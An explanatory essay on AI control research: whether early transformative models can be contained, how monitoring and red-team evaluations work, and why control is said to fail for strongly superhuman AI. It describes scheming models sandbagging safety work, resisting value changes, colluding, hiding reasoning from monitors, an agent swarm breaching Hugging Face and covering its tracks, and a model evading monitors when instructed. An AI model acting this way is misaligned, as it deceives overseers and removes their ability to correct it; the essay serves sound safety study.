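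Such behaviour would be unsafe even if the model had good intentions. A model that resists changes to its values for kind reasons also resists correction if those values are mistaken. Secretly underperforming on safety research is close to the sabotage that Redwood fears most, whatever the motive.

If no model has been caught in a full-blown scheme, either the models aren't scheming, which Greenblatt calls "Easyland", or they are scheming but waiting and have not given themselves away, which he calls "Lurkville". The two would look the same from outside. He thinks people could be confident they were in Easyland if they knew that models weren't capable of scheming without getting caught.

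AI companies already use arguments of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* presents tests of whether a model can understand its situation and evade oversight. The paper argues that a model that fails these tests very likely can't scheme successfully, and makes that case for the Gemini models of the time. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 supports the company's alignment assessment with a separate claim that the model could not have undermined that assessment, partly because the model was unreliable on complex tasks.

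So even the companies' assurances about their models' motives rest partly on what the models cannot do. That is reasonable for weak models, but it won't last if the models keep improving. Greenblatt thinks an important limitation of current models is that they do much of their complicated thinking in text people can read. He expects developers to build models that reason or store shared memories in a form people can't read, probably before AI fully automates AI research. He says he would then become much more worried about schemers, including those nobody has caught.

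## Will the first transformative models still be controllable?

The AI control agenda depends on models becoming transformatively useful before they become uncontrollable. Redwood Research can't prove that this will happen, but it argues that the reverse order would require an odd combination of abilities. The first model to be of much use for research would also have to be the first that no practical precaution could contain.

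### How superhuman is too superhuman?

The argument depends on a category of skill that Redwood Research calls "qualitatively wildly superhuman". A skill belongs in this category if a team of people with good tools and perhaps several months could not work out how the model's output produces its effect. It also belongs if the team could not do the same thing itself, but the model could do it without obviously thinking for a long time. The most worrying case would be code that looks ordinary to every reviewer but has an effect that none of them could have foreseen.

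Beating experts is much easier than meeting this standard. A model could be better at breaking into computers than nearly every security professional and still not qualify, as long as a good team with weeks to study what it had done could understand it. Redwood also excludes models that are superhuman only because they work fast or in large numbers. It thinks people can manage these models if they understand each important step.

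Speed is hard to separate from quality, though. A model that thinks 30 times as fast as a person does three months of human thinking in three days, and it might produce a plan that no reviewer would have considered. It then matters a great deal whether people can read the model's thinking.

In most fields, a model could be wildly superhuman without putting anyone in danger. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played moves that people did not expect, and this was harmless. Redwood Research worries about a few fields, mainly hacking, persuasion, and the manipulation of scientific results or conceptual arguments. If a model were wildly superhuman in one of these, the safeguards and the tests would probably both fail, because reviewers could not tell whether its output was safe and the red team could not find out what it was able to do.

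### Why usefulness should come first

A company with a model that is wildly superhuman at everything would almost certainly have had a weaker model first, about as good as the best human scientists. That weaker model would already have been transformatively useful, because the company could run a huge number of copies quickly and cheaply. The first transformative model should therefore not be wildly superhuman in general.

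The harder case is a lopsided model, one that is roughly human-level at research but far better than humans at something dangerous. A developer might create one on purpose. In an example from Redwood Research, a company trains its general-purpose model on so much protein data that the model can design useful new proteins by methods nobody understands. Redwood concedes that control could not make it safe to use those proteins widely unless the company found a more understandable way to do the task. But the company could put the protein knowledge in a separate tool. The safety and security jobs on Karnofsky's list also don't seem to need superhuman skill in a dangerous field.

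A model might also gain a dangerous skill as a by-product of training for useful work. For example, if the only large collection of training text were chat logs of people extorting one another, a developer might have to build a model that excels at extortion to get a competent assistant. Actual training data is nothing like this, and Redwood expects skill at hacking and persuasion to rise roughly in line with general ability, provided that developers don't train for it far more than for the work they want done.

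Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that language models sometimes become good at a task such as writing limericks suddenly, and asked whether the same could happen with a skill useful for escaping. Greenblatt called this one of the top five concerns with the approach. He thought the most direct way for a model to become massively superhuman at finding security flaws would be to understand code in general extremely well, in which case it would have been very useful at some earlier point.

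This is a good reason to expect AI to become useful before it becomes uncontrollable, but we can infer little from it about how long the gap will be. In *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, Greenblatt thought control should be roughly possible "unless we get unlucky with the capability profile". It would be bad luck, for example, if a company could turn its best controllable AI into an uncontrollable one just by letting it search through more possibilities.

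Habryka's most important objection in the same dialogue was that a model may be far more capable than anyone can get it to show. He said that models are vastly superhuman at predicting the next piece of a text, but that he could not get anything like that performance out of them on other tasks. A scheming model might be able to use such hidden abilities for its own aims. Greenblatt agreed that this could be "pretty bad", especially if the abilities were wildly superhuman. Redwood's essay considers an extreme case in which developers can't get even human-level work out of a model until its hidden abilities are wildly superhuman. It argues that this is unlikely, because training on good human demonstrations, with some reinforcement learning, would probably produce human-level work sooner.

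Redwood also has to show that a model without wildly superhuman skills would struggle to escape careful control, which it admits is harder to justify briefly. Every safeguard it has considered fails under some conditions, and its optimism comes from working through many cases from the model's point of view. The model can't practise much, often can't tell a real opportunity from a staged one, and may ruin its position with one mistake. This sounds plausible, but outsiders can't easily check a judgement based on so many cases.

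The people making the argument aren't certain of it either. A reply defending it in *On requiring very good capability evaluations* gives a 10% to 20% chance that early transformative AI could use strategies so unlike human ones that people's defences would not carry over. The reply adds that there would quite likely be good warning signs.

The claim therefore holds only under three conditions. The model's abilities must be fairly even, at least in the dangerous fields. People must be able to read most of its reasoning, or at least enough to stop it from developing long plans in secret. Its developer must treat control as a "core organizational priority". Events in 2026 tested all three conditions.

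### Hacking

In 2024 Shlegeris told Filan that it would be extremely inconvenient if a model could write, on its first attempt, code that exploits an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system and looks normal to a weaker model reading it. He considered this an extreme level of skill, so a model would need a very large jump in ability to reach it without warning.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, which eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes as the company's highest. With the right tools and access, the model can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

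This does not reach Redwood's threshold. Human experts also find unknown flaws and invent ways to exploit them, and other experts can usually understand the attack once they see it. OpenAI's description doesn't suggest that Astra's exploits would baffle a good team for months, or that Astra could get one past a reviewer on the first try. It is also easier for a model to attack a system when it has the right tools and access than to attack its own developer while the developer watches everything it does.

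Astra weakens the expectation that AI abilities will advance evenly. A leading company has put a model in its top category of cyber danger, while AI still speeds up research by far less than the 30-fold Redwood had in mind. If models' hacking ability stays ahead of their research ability, the first transformative model will be a much better hacker than Redwood's picture of a top human scientist suggests, and companies will have less room for error in containing it.

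One of Redwood's precautions has also become less reassuring. In 2024, Redwood doubted that a model with human-level programming skill would notice unknown flaws just by reading large amounts of code in training. If one did, a company could probably afford to write new software and keep most of its models from seeing the source code. This precaution would protect against flaws a model remembered from training, but it would do less against a model that could find new flaws while it worked, unless the company also kept that model from examining the new software.

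### Persuasion

Redwood Research's reassurance about persuasion has held up less well. It observed in 2024 that language models' skill at persuasion, relative to their skill at science, did not seem particularly high compared with people's. Shlegeris told Filan that ChatGPT's understanding of people had not amazed him. Greenblatt added that evolution and ordinary life had given people far more practice at understanding one another than at, say, programming, so there was no strong reason to expect models to surpass people at persuasion in particular.

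AI models are now more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person, and rated it again. In the first experiment, conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

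The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a chat about something unrelated. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p, and AI increased it by about 21p.

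No individual persuader beat the AI average by more than chance would explain. Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them the AI's instructions and what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The debaters had averaged 54 words a reply and taken about a minute and a half over each one, while the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came mostly from the number of factual claims it could fit in, which was about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 under the limits.

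This is superhuman persuasion through speed and quantity, which Redwood had said people could probably manage. An AI company controls the length and frequency of its model's messages, so it could impose a similar limit on the model's conversations with the staff who check its work, although reviewers sometimes need the long version. Nothing in the results resembles a message so persuasive that a careful team could not see how it worked.

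The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. But a company's staff would be talking to their models every day, and there might not be months for the effects to fade.

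Greenblatt thought in 2024 that control could "pretty likely" handle a model as good as some of the best human manipulators, though it would be difficult. This evidence suggests that companies may have to handle models that are somewhat better at manipulation than that. The experiments also used models older than Astra, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But shifting a stranger's opinion of a policy is quite different from persuading a trained employee to ignore an alarm, especially when the company reads the messages and tests the employee with staged ones.

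Participants were poor at noticing false claims, which also matters for the manipulation of research. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The participants were members of the public, not scientists with time to check, so this is far from showing that a model could corrupt a research programme. But it suggests that reviewers should not rely on their sense of whether a long, well-supported report seems honest.

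### Can people still read the reasoning?

Current models do much of their complicated thinking in text called a chain of thought, which developers can search for signs of a plot. AI researchers sometimes call reasoning "neuralese" when it stays inside the model as numbers nobody can interpret. Redwood Research named extensive neuralese as one of the main reasons the first transformative models might be uncontrollable.

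Hidden reasoning would make several parts of control harder. A model that could think privately for a long time might find attacks that the red team had missed. Monitors would have less to read, and testers would find it harder to bring out everything the model could do. Redwood Research thinks that if copies of the model could also send one another messages that people cannot interpret, it would be virtually impossible to stop them from working together.

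Redwood thought control might still work if some tasks needed hidden reasoning equivalent to three months of human thought, but not if they needed the equivalent of 1,000 years. For comparison, it guessed that GPT-4 could do the equivalent of a few seconds of human thought before it had to write something down.

By 2026, models could do much more reasoning without writing it out. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra probably succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, although it did too well for the tests to measure it precisely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated 30 minutes from mathematics problems alone. The researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028, and they had not expected 30 minutes until the end of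 the decade.

Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or 1,000 times as long as half an hour, so models are about ten doublings away from even the amount that Redwood thought tolerable. The two measures are not quite the same, since one concerns the length of tasks and the other the length of uninterrupted thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also calls its results a lower bound on what models can do, because models may not be used to being forced into short answers. The paper stresses that it measured how much reasoning models could hide, not how much they do hide.

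OpenAI's findings about Astra are more troubling than the half-hour figure. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. According to Forkast, the score on OpenAI's measure of that control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as describing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability".

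When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These abilities weaken one of the safeguards that make the ordering claim plausible, even though AI is not yet transformatively useful by Redwood's definition.

The result doesn't refute the claim, because OpenAI had instructed the model to misbehave. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The result also doesn't mean that Astra could hide its abilities from a red team that trained it on the task, because a model can fool someone reading its reasoning without being able to resist training.

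The cause of the decline is less clear. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design in which information passes through the same layers of the model repeatedly before any text comes out. Forkast blames a design of this kind for making Astra's reasoning less legible. The safety experts Fortune interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could read none of the reasoning, though they were not necessarily worried about its effect on Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

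Redwood Research has proposed that companies disclose how much unreadable reasoning their designs allow. Redwood's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, which builds on work at Google DeepMind, sets out a way to measure this by the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without passing through a form people can interpret, such as written text. If companies published the figure, outsiders could see whether a new design was using up the remaining margin before anyone released a model built on it.

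In 2024 Redwood Research took some comfort in the idea that transformative AI would be less likely to rely on unreadable reasoning if it came soon. Astra makes this less reassuring. Of the conditions Redwood named, readable reasoning has weakened most in 2026, partly because companies can choose designs that make reasoning harder to read. A design that saves computing power could spread through the industry within a few models, even if nobody had found another way to monitor their thinking.

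### Do developers treat control as a priority?

Redwood's claim is about what a careful company could do. Shlegeris told Filan that if Google put as much work into control as it puts into security and reliability, it could probably use very powerful AI for a huge amount of work with relatively little risk of a takeover. He compared the job to when large companies stopped automatically trusting the computers in their own offices and had to rebuild their networks. He expected control to take a lot of tedious work but no major breakthroughs in computer science.

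OpenAI fell short of that standard in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. A headline collected on Redwood Research's home page describes a swarm of 700 agents that tried to cover its tracks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not conclude that its agents had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

The company could have controlled these models. Redwood's basic precautions include cutting off unauthorised communication between agents, such as the message board they used, and a company that made control a priority would expect to learn of such an attack before its victim announced it. The incident is therefore weak evidence about when models will become uncontrollable, but much better evidence that a company can lose control of models it could have contained. Greenblatt had said in the dialogue with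 Habryka that he was "pretty scared" of a future in which AI companies failed to grasp how much vigilance control requires.

OpenAI had tightened its practices by the time it released Astra in September. It isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and monitored everything Astra did inside the company, including its chain of thought. It also began monitoring all external work in which Astra used tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost", which suggests that it treats control as more than a formality.

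Control is still the secondary defence at OpenAI, which calls alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer. Redwood wants companies to invest at least about as much in control as in alignment. OpenAI also requires an alignment evaluation before allowing internal use of a model, whereas Redwood would want a control evaluation at that point if the model might be scheming.

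## Why do its proponents say that control fails for strongly superhuman AI?

In their 2024 essay arguing for control, Greenblatt and Shlegeris conceded that even a company that made control its top priority could not rely on it indefinitely. They expected that once companies were working with "wildly superintelligent" AI, Redwood Research's term for strongly superhuman AI, nobody could ensure safety without alignment or some other method that does not treat the model as a black box. They reasoned that control only works if the capability gap between the strongest models and the people and weaker models checking them is small enough.

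A black-box method uses only a model's inputs, its outputs and ordinary training. Redwood excluded methods that read the model's internal signals because it saw no way to become confident that they would work on a schemer. One of these is the coup probe, which Redwood itself had proposed as a simple detector for the internal signals that accompany flagrant misbehaviour. The probe might work well, but only if the model represents "this is a dangerous action" in a form the probe can detect, and a red team could easily build a model that doesn't.

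The concession therefore leaves open whether a better understanding of models' internals could keep stronger AI safe. Redwood thought it "exceedingly unlikely", though not impossible, that there is a black-box method that works at any level of ability.

### Trusted labour falls behind

Suppose a company's reviewers can read a random 3% of what its model produces, and a scheming model needs to take five harmful actions to escape. The reviewers have about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of the five. If the model's output grows thirtyfold and the company hires no more reviewers, they can read only 0.1% of it, and their chance falls to about 0.5%.

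A sensible company could have a trusted model pick out the most suspicious outputs for review instead of choosing them at random, and with enough computing power that model could look at every output. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, therefore considers a shortage of reviewers less fundamental than the other obstacles to restraining a superintelligence, though he thinks it could cause serious trouble in practice.

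The more basic problem is that a checker can read everything and still not recognise an attack. The developer trusts the checking model because it is weak, and would need other evidence that a much stronger one was not scheming before using it, which brings back the problem of alignment. Redwood therefore regards alignment as the obvious successor to control, since progress on it would let developers trust more capable checkers.

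Redwood's optimism about early transformative AI also depends on how good the trusted models are. Redwood said it would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were carefully colluding against its developers, because the developers could not then use GPT-4 as a monitor.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. The study used four games that pit the two against each other, and worked out how performance in each game depends on a model's general ability. It then calculated how often oversight would succeed if a developer used trusted models to check a stronger one, then used that model as the trusted checker for the next, and so on. The study measured the gap in Elo points, a chess rating scale on which a player rated 400 points lower can expect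 to win about one point in every eleven.

At a gap of 400 points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about unmasking hidden enemies), 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code, and 9.4% in a game called Wargames. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These results suggest that a chain of checkers does not remove the problem, and that the gap a developer can tolerate depends heavily on the task. The rates are not estimates of the chance of catastrophe, because a real developer would also limit what the model could do.

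A company might instead ask other copies of the strong model to do the checking, and slip in fake attacks to see whether the copies report them. Carlsmith calls this "an extremely dicey game" when the models are superintelligent. People would need the copies' help because they could not recognise superhuman attacks themselves, and they would also be unable to recognise superhuman ways of colluding.

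### Nobody can follow what the model does

Carlsmith distinguishes strategies that people could not have thought of from strategies that they cannot recognise even while an AI is carrying them out. People can't block the first kind in advance, but they may still catch it in progress. The second kind gets past monitoring as well as advance safeguards.

Once a good team could study a model's actions for months without understanding them, more reviewers and more time do not help. The company can either block such actions or accept a risk it cannot estimate.

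People could also lose track of what a model is doing even if its reasoning is entirely in plain English. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines a model whose written reasoning grows until it resembles the records of an entire simulated society. Advanced AI may not take this form, but if it did, nobody could read more than a tiny fraction of the reasoning, and spot checks would not help much because every passage would depend on so many others. Some part of the society would probably be discussing deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned. People might also learn little about the reasoning's effects from reading it, just as a charity's staff can endlessly discuss reducing poverty while the charity often achieves something quite different.

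### The tests miss the best attack

A control evaluation is only as good as the attacks its red team can think of. The team can train a model to carry out an attack, but somebody has to come up with the attack first. Redwood says the red team must be at least as good at finding attacks as a scheming model would be. The team can make up for a modest difference in ability because it has months to work and is free to fail. But a strongly superhuman model might find a kind of attack that no person would have found.

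Carlsmith describes how a company could safely test whether a model could escape by a five-step route. The red team tries each step separately, so that no single success leads to a real escape. But the team has to know what the steps are. It could instead attack a replica of the company's systems, but nobody could be sure that the replica included whatever feature of the real systems a superintelligence would exploit.

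Asking the model to reveal its own best attack would not solve this. Redwood doubts that black-box control can work at every level of ability mainly because of "inaccessible information", which is information that a model has but people cannot reliably get out of it because they cannot check its answers. This could include the most effective way around a company's safeguards. In that case, a red team's failure to find an attack would be little evidence that the model could not find one.

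### Safe restrictions make the model useless

A developer can respond to all these problems by letting the model do less. With early transformative AI, this need not sacrifice much of the model's usefulness. Redwood suggests, for example, that a company could avoid using its most powerful models in a field where their work is hard to check. But a strongly superhuman model's work would be hard to check in nearly every field, and avoiding work that people could not follow would mean giving up much of what made the model worth building.

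A heavily restricted model would still have some value, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Engineers might need only a few weeks to understand a battery design they would not have come up with in a decade. But a fast model would produce far more than anyone could check. If it wrote one research plan an hour and a team needed three months to study each plan, a company with ten teams could study only 40 of the 8,760 plans written each year, while a competitor that skipped this step could use all of them.

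### What "control fails" can mean

When people say that control fails for superhuman AI, they may mean any of three things, and Redwood's essay includes all three in one sentence:

1. Control stops working. The model could defeat any safeguards that the developer is able to put in place.
2. The developer can no longer verify control. The safeguards might hold, but no test the developer can run would show whether they do.
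3. Control becomes unaffordable. Safeguards that would work exist, but they slow the model down or restrict it so much that the developer won't use them.

If control is too expensive or slow for developers to use, more money or less competition would help. A government project with no close rival could accept delays that would ruin a company in a race, and an agreement between companies could make the same safeguards practical for all of them without any technical progress. But these measures would not help once the model could beat every available safeguard.

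A developer that can no longer verify control has no good reason to think it is safe, even if it is. It may also keep getting reassuring results, because a red team that can't find the best attack will report that it found none. For deciding whether to keep using the model, this uncertainty is nearly as bad as knowing that the safeguards have failed.

The three failures need not happen at the same time. A company under heavy pressure will probably find control too burdensome before it encounters the other two failures, since it feels the burden of every restriction immediately. A richer or more patient developer might keep using control until it could no longer trust its tests. Someone who says that control "won't scale" should therefore say which failure they mean, because companies could abandon control long before it becomes technically impossible.

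### The limit is gradual

Proponents concede that control can't ensure safety with strongly superhuman AI, but it could fall well short of that and still be worth having. In a reply to Wentworth's essay, Shlegeris said that control techniques probably reduce the risk even from models that are "moderately superintelligent", adding "whatever that means".

To see how this fits with the concession, suppose there is a 25% chance that a model schemes. Without safeguards, a scheming model would cause a catastrophe 90% of the time, and with them 60% of the time. The overall risk would be:

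without safeguards: 25% × 90% = 22.5%

with safeguards: 25% × 60% = 15%

The safeguards would remove a third of the risk of catastrophe, which is a large benefit, but the result would still not be safe.

Greenblatt has guessed that control will probably be breaking down by the time models are even slightly smarter than any human, unless it turns out to be quite easy or a developer does it very well. This is compatible with Shlegeris's less gloomy-sounding remark, because a safeguard that is breaking down can still stop some attacks. Neither has said what score on any existing test should lead a company to stop relying on control.

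Control also starts to weaken well before AI becomes strongly superhuman. Redwood thought some early models might pass an evaluation so cautious that a company could use them even if it were certain they were scheming. It expected this standard to be too hard to meet for transformatively useful models, so their developers would also need some evidence that scheming was unlikely. It also said control would be considerably more difficult if a model's actions were "quite hard to understand", rather than impossible.

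### Who else accepts a limit?

Carlsmith reaches almost the same conclusion as Redwood in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He discusses "option control", which means shaping what an AI is able to do rather than what it wants. A developer can do this by limiting the AI's abilities or by strengthening its surroundings. Limiting abilities cannot be the whole answer for superintelligence, which by definition is vastly better than people at every mental task. Strengthening the surroundings could in principle be enough, but Carlsmith expects that people would need superhuman help to do it, and they would have to be able to trust that help.

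Option control also includes making cooperation more attractive. A company might promise an AI resources or legal protections if it behaves well, or reward it for reporting that it is misaligned. Carlsmith is most hopeful about making such offers to weaker AIs, which are in a poor position to seize power. A superintelligence that could easily take over would have little reason to accept, because it could get more by taking over.

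He does not think either approach ever becomes worthless. An AI that is less likely to win a fight has more reason to accept an offer, so imperfect restrictions could still affect its choice. But he thinks developers should rely heavily on option control only temporarily, and that they will probably need a "mature science of motivation control" by the time they build full superintelligence.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) includes control as a second line of defence in case alignment fails. It plans for AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves new risks from superintelligence to future work. This limit is mainly a matter of timing, and the paper doesn't claim that control is impossible beyond that level. It expects AI to improve without large sudden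 jumps as developers add computing power and research, which would let developers prepare for the next few stages and correct their mistakes along the way.

That reasoning is sound as long as developers have time to make the corrections. Shah and colleagues explicitly assume nothing about how fast AI will progress in calendar time, and they think AI could greatly accelerate that progress, so "the next few stages" might last only months. They also expect supervision to get harder as the gap between overseer and AI widens. They intend to use AI to help with supervision, so they too will need to know which AIs they can trust.

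The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, makes a more sweeping case. Its *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* says people in the field widely believe that current techniques can't make superintelligent AI safe. It quotes OpenAI's 2023 admission that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". MIRI also argues that developers grow modern AIs through automated training rather than designing them in the usual sense, and then patch faults they barely understand. Its examples include Grok, xAI's chatbot, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

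MIRI uses "control" in the everyday sense of getting an AI to do what its developers want. An episode like Grok's is a failure of alignment in the broad sense, and is weak evidence about whether good safeguards could contain a model trying to defeat them. MIRI's evidence is more relevant to what happens after control fails. Redwood expects developers to turn to alignment at that point, and MIRI's examples suggest that developers are not ready to do so.

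### Could institutions or mathematical proofs contain superhuman AI?

One can reasonably argue that control has no such limit, because people already manage others who are much cleverer than they are. A judge can settle a dispute between two engineers without being able to do either one's job, because each engineer has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Companies use auditors, divide up important powers and write contracts that reward honesty. None of these methods requires the person in charge to foresee every possible fraud.

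Similarly, Redwood points out that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has protected enormous holdings even though many people would profit from breaking in. A company could likewise surround a superhuman AI with rival systems, require several layers of approval, and offer good rewards for exposing a plot. Carlsmith suggests that an AI's choice between cooperating and rebelling may depend partly on whether the law lets it own property and make contracts.

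But human institutions have only had to deal with human cleverness. Even the smartest fraudster has to sleep, can't copy himself, and uses tricks that an investigator can understand afterwards. Redwood thought that controlling even early transformative AI would probably be harder overall than Coinbase's job. The judge also depends on the two engineers remaining opponents. Redwood notes that in some research on supervising AI, two models argue before a judge and each tries to win, whereas a control scheme has to work even if both models conspire to mislead the judge. Institutions would be most useful if the AIs had different goals, which a company could not assume about copies of the same model.

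Formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property, do better where Redwood's argument is strongest. A short, simple program can check a proof line by line and catch any wrong step, however much cleverer the author is. In the best case, a company would let a superhuman model produce only proofs, and software that came with a proof of its important properties. The company could then get new mathematics and much more secure programs without trusting the model at all.

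A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. People can state precisely that a program never reads another user's files, but nobody knows how to do the same for the claim that a research plan will not help its author seize power. A proof about software may also not cover a flaw in the chip that runs it. Shah and colleagues considered safety approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees but were unsure whether these would be ready in time.

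For some tasks whose answers a simple program can check, people could probably use AI safely even if it is far beyond the level at which control otherwise fails. Planning a research programme and advising a government are not such tasks, so a company that limited its model to checkable proofs would have to leave that work to people or weaker AI.

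## What has to be achieved while control still works?

Control gives people time, so its value depends on what they do with that time. Suppose a company keeps a scheming model under control for a year, makes a fortune from it, and then builds a strongly superhuman successor by the same methods. The company has probably only postponed the catastrophe. Habryka says at the start of *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* that it would be nice to use controlled AIs to make more things and get richer, but that by default the control measures will fail at some point as the AIs become more competent. The company therefore needs a safe way to stop relying on those measures before they fail.

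### The routes out

Greenblatt answered with four "outs", by which he meant uses for early transformative AI that could lead somewhere safe:

1. Make these AIs trustworthy enough for handover. Greenblatt set a high standard for this. It would have to be fine to give the AIs full power over the world, either because they would be good successors to humanity or because they would reliably accept correction from people.
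2. Use them to develop ways of aligning or controlling the next generation. The stronger models might then be safe enough for some extremely demanding jobs without being safe enough to run everything.
3. Use the advantage they provide to keep anyone from building stronger AI for a long time. The developer would do this in partnership with one or more governments. Greenblatt sometimes calls it "human-ish-level AI and bombs go a long way".
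4. Find an alternative to stronger AI, such as running copies of human minds on computers or making living people more intelligent. He thought these projects would be very hard to speed up without extremely capable AI.

A company can combine these routes. If it holds off on building stronger models, it has more time to make its existing ones trustworthy, and if it aligns several successive generations, it may end up with one that is fit for handover. Greenblatt admitted that every route leaves some problems for later. He also thought that aligning AI well enough for any level of capability might be very hard, but weaker achievements could be enough.

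Karnofsky's list of tasks shows what the work might involve from day to day. His *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* features two imaginary organisations. Magma is an AI company, and IAIA is an international AI agency, which he considers the more speculative of the two. Redwood Research quotes his account of what they could do with AI that is safe to use:

- Alignment: Magma uses its current systems to align stronger ones and shares the methods. IAIA might require any system above a certain capability to do as well in alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best methods Magma knows.
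- Security: Magma offers tools that find and patch security holes, and IAIA may require governments and companies to accept audits.
- Competition: Magma's systems do useful work throughout the economy, which makes it harder for a rogue AI or a careless developer to earn money and gain influence.
- Monitoring: Magma searches the data it can see for signs of dangerous AIs at work. With enough authority, IAIA could also place monitoring AIs inside other organisations.
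- Enforcing agreements: IAIA uses AI to check that nobody is building powerful models without passing the required safety tests.
- Advice: AI systems help both organisations work out where the next dangers will come from and whether competing AI companies should cooperate or merge.

Only the first task makes the next model safe. Most of the others make the world harder to attack or help slow down other developers, so they serve the third route more than the second. Greenblatt usefully suggested also building tools that make it cheap and easy for other developers to control models of similar ability, since even a careful company could be harmed by someone else's uncontrolled model.

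The tasks also differ in how well they suit a model that might be scheming. If the model claims to have closed a security hole, an engineer can try to break in. If it advises Magma not to merge with a rival, the company may not learn whether the advice was good until years after acting on it. Controlled AI should therefore be most useful for security and for checking agreements, and will be least useful for strategy, where the company would need to trust the model's judgement.

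### Handing safety work over to AI

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, worked out the handover route in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). He thinks human researchers should concentrate on building AIs that can safely replace them, and leave those AIs to solve the problem of superintelligence. His main reason is that weaker AIs are easier to evaluate. He also expects these AIs to have more time in effect, since at ten times human speed they could do five years of work in six months.

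Clymer says a developer has handed over when AIs do most of its AI R&D and human oversight no longer has much effect on safety. This can happen without anyone deciding on it. He imagines a researcher whose AIs complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day, which would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. The researcher may still approve each deployment, but she can't know what she is approving.

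He judges handover by comparing AIs with the people they would replace, who make mistakes, leak secrets and sometimes have bad motives. To do better, the AIs must be more capable than those people at everything the job requires, and more trustworthy.

Developers could check capability fairly directly. For example, they could remove all the AI safety research of 2024 from a model's training data and see whether it rediscovers the results. Trust is harder, because the AIs have to go on behaving as well as they did in the tests. Clymer offers four arguments that a developer could combine:

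- The AIs are roughly aligned when they start, and they keep checking one another for signs of drift.
- The AIs police one another under an arrangement that only fails if several of them misbehave at about the same time. Clymer compares this to Romania under Nicolae Ceaușescu, who stayed in power for nearly a decade after most of the country had come to despise him, because his opponents could not easily coordinate.
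- Controlled AIs have already studied whether to hand over, and have done so much work on the question that more human research would be unlikely to change the answer.
- The AIs have reasons to behave, such as a share of the profits or a reward for exposing another AI's misconduct.

The third argument shows most clearly how control could lead to handover. People would keep complete records of the AIs' research and check parts of it. A reviewer might think of an objection, ask whether the AIs had considered it, and find where in the records they had. If the AIs did the work honestly and well, the developer could rely on its conclusion, even a conclusion that people should hand over to a different AI. This requires research that people can check piece by piece, and a control evaluation in which a red team plants errors to see whether the reviewers find them.

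Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected in the comments that people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones have no obvious way to train an AI to produce good ones. He suspected that Clymer's many diagrams hid this gap, much as inventors of perpetual-motion machines make their designs so complicated that they lose track of how the laws of physics apply.

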